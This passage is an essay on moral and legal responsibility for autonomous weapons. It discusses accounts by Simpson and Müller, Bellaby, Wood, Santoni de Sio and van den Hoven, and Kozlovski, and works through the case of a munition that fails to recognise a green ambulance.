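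In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case, but deny that this makes the weapon impermissible. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control but too immature to be responsible. Simpson and Müller answer that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the children's killings. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, and they think the same applies to machines.

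They then compare weapons to bridges. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is at fault. If the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is at fault, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted resources. For autonomous weapons, regulators would set the required reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapons only in the conditions it assumes. Even if they all did so, a weapon might still kill some civilians, and nobody would be to blame.

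Simpson and Müller judge an autonomous weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly. They require that enemy civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that this risk be as low as technically feasible. Similarly, a dam exposes the villagers below it to a new danger, but they still benefit if it is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents.

This is a good answer to the demand that someone be blamed for every death, but it is hard to apply. Suppose the standard allows one wrongful strike in 100, and two of the munition's first 50 strikes are wrongful. A weapon that exactly met the standard would make at least two wrongful strikes in 50 about 9 per cent of the time, so the medics' families could wait years to learn whether anyone was at fault. The comparison also has to cover the whole campaign. If the munition is half as likely as soldiers to kill civilians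 in any one attack, but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, civilians face one and a half times the risk.

People may owe compensation for a harm even if they aren't to blame for it. Simpson and Müller say that a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who would hold states responsible for "war torts". These are harms caused by autonomous weapons that no individual intended in the way criminal law requires.

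### Hiding behind the machine

Learned software appears independent, which creates the illusion that the people behind it are not responsible for the harm it causes. This illusion worries Bellaby more than the possibility that no one is responsible. Bellaby uses three tests to identify who is responsible: whether a person had a duty of care, what they knew or should have known, and how their actions contributed to the harm. Adding people to the chain doesn't reduce the responsibility of those already in it.

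On these tests, careful programmers bear a little responsibility, while commanders and policymakers bear the most because they decide whether and how to use the weapon. Bellaby considers the soldier who presses the launch button "causally insignificant". This seems hasty, because a soldier who has just seen an ambulance drive into the search area may be the only person with both the knowledge and the opportunity to prevent the deaths.

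Bellaby agrees with Sparrow that commanders would have to answer for choices they can't directly control, and treats this as a reason against such weapons. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, thinks commanders have more control than this suggests. Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", where people set the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. People can control a weapon through the policy loop alone, by choosing its sensors, confidence thresholds, search area and time limit.

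Suppose an officer wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed. The available weapon sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks, so the officer sends it at night, when few bulldozers are out. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that the officer was still in control, just like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building knowing civilians might be inside. The weapon is "will-extending" because it carries out what a competent user wanted and the user understood the risk. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

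By contrast, software that recommends targets can be a "will-offloading" system. It may leave every strike to a human, but a human who simply defers to it is no longer making the decision. On this view, an unsupervised munition can be under better human control than a system like Lavender, whose users reportedly did little to check its suggestions.

This usefully corrects the idea that a human at the trigger guarantees control, but people can also offload their will before launch. A commander who accepts the factory thresholds and trusts a classifier without knowing how it fails has deferred to the machine as much as Lavender's users did. The grenade comparison also assumes that the user knows the weapon's typical mistakes. Wood's officer knew about the bulldozers, but the commander in our example may not know that green ambulances are a problem.

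### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the campaigner Richard Moyes, and for years nobody said exactly what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that does this would detect children if they were present and act accordingly, and would detect none if they were absent. A system can get good results without meeting this requirement. For example, one classifier told huskies from wolves by tracking the snow in most of the wolf photographs instead of the animals, much as the munition's software learned to recognise ambulances by their white paint.

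*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This person needn't be in control when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

Wood rejects the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to reasons. A thermostat can't detect that a visitor needs a warm room for medical reasons, but it is still under its owner's control, and the law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people involved as part of the system and allow designers to satisfy the condition by changing the surroundings. A driverless car that can't cope with cyclists may be under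 meaningful control if it has its own lane. Operating limits serve the same purpose for a munition. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them, but these restrictions let a commander foresee the results.

A partial specification can therefore meet the tracking condition when the list of constraints is good, the sensors work and the limits exclude most of what the list omits. But *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to immediate reasons without responding to more distant ones. For example, the munition might destroy armoured vehicles exactly as ordered and ruin the town that the operation was meant to protect.

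Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the deeper difficulty that the relevant reasons often don't favour one option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either. If the choice between sparing the medics some risk and stopping the vehicle is sometimes like this, the munition then has no correct answer to track. People could settle such cases beforehand by making the munition abort. The reasons still wouldn't require aborting, but a person would have chosen it and could defend that choice.

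The tracing condition is hard to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it and how well its operators are trained. Few generals will have time for all this. Nobody meets the condition if the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that using it properly is the commander's job, while the commander accepts the job but overestimates the weapon.

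Governments have adopted some of this language without making it binding. According to Wood, the UN expert group now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and, in its 2025 draft, asks for effects that are "traceable and explainable" to those responsible. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) still calls for meaningful human control.

### Who could have foreseen the green ambulance?

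Suppose the munition's classifier gave the ambulance a 10 per cent chance of being a medical vehicle, below the 20 per cent threshold the weapons office had set for treating something as medical. The people involved could have foreseen different things.

| Choice | Who made it | What they could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, all of white ambulances | Developers | That the software might miss ambulances of other colours |
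| 20 per cent threshold for medical vehicles | Weapons office | Roughly how many ambulances it would miss in trials, and how many ordinary trucks would cause an abort |
| Search area and two-hour limit | Commander | That medical vehicles use the road, and that this enemy paints them green |
| Abort only if the munition recognises something protected | Designers, with the army's approval | That any ambulance the munition failed to recognise would get no protection |

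If the developers noticed the problem with their pictures and hid it, they are reckless in Burri's sense. If they put a clear warning in the manual, and the commander read it and knew about the green ambulances, most of the blame moves to the commander. The weapons office could have saved the medics by setting the threshold at 5 per cent, but the munition would then have aborted near many ordinary trucks. Its choice is defensible if it used realistic trials to weigh the danger to medics against the aborted attacks, but negligent if it just picked a round number without doing so.

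It is also quite possible that nobody had all the relevant information. The developers knew that their pictures showed only white ambulances, but not where the army would send the munition. The commander's staff knew that the enemy's ambulances were green, but not that colour mattered to the software. Neither group could have predicted the strike from what it knew, so the tracing condition fails. Even so, somebody was responsible for getting such facts to the commander. If the army gave nobody that job, the blame belongs to the senior officers and officials who fielded the munition without assigning it.

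Finally, suppose the developers had included green ambulances, the trials had gone well, the commander had checked the road that morning, and the classifier still failed on this truck. Simpson and Müller would say nobody is to blame, provided the munition met a fair standard. But Kozlovski distinguishes deserving blame from being able to explain and justify what happened. The commander could still tell the medics' families why the munition was in that area, and the weapons office could explain the 20 per cent. The families are much less likely to find anyone who could explain why the software gave a truck with a visible red cross only a 10 per cent chance of being an ambulance.
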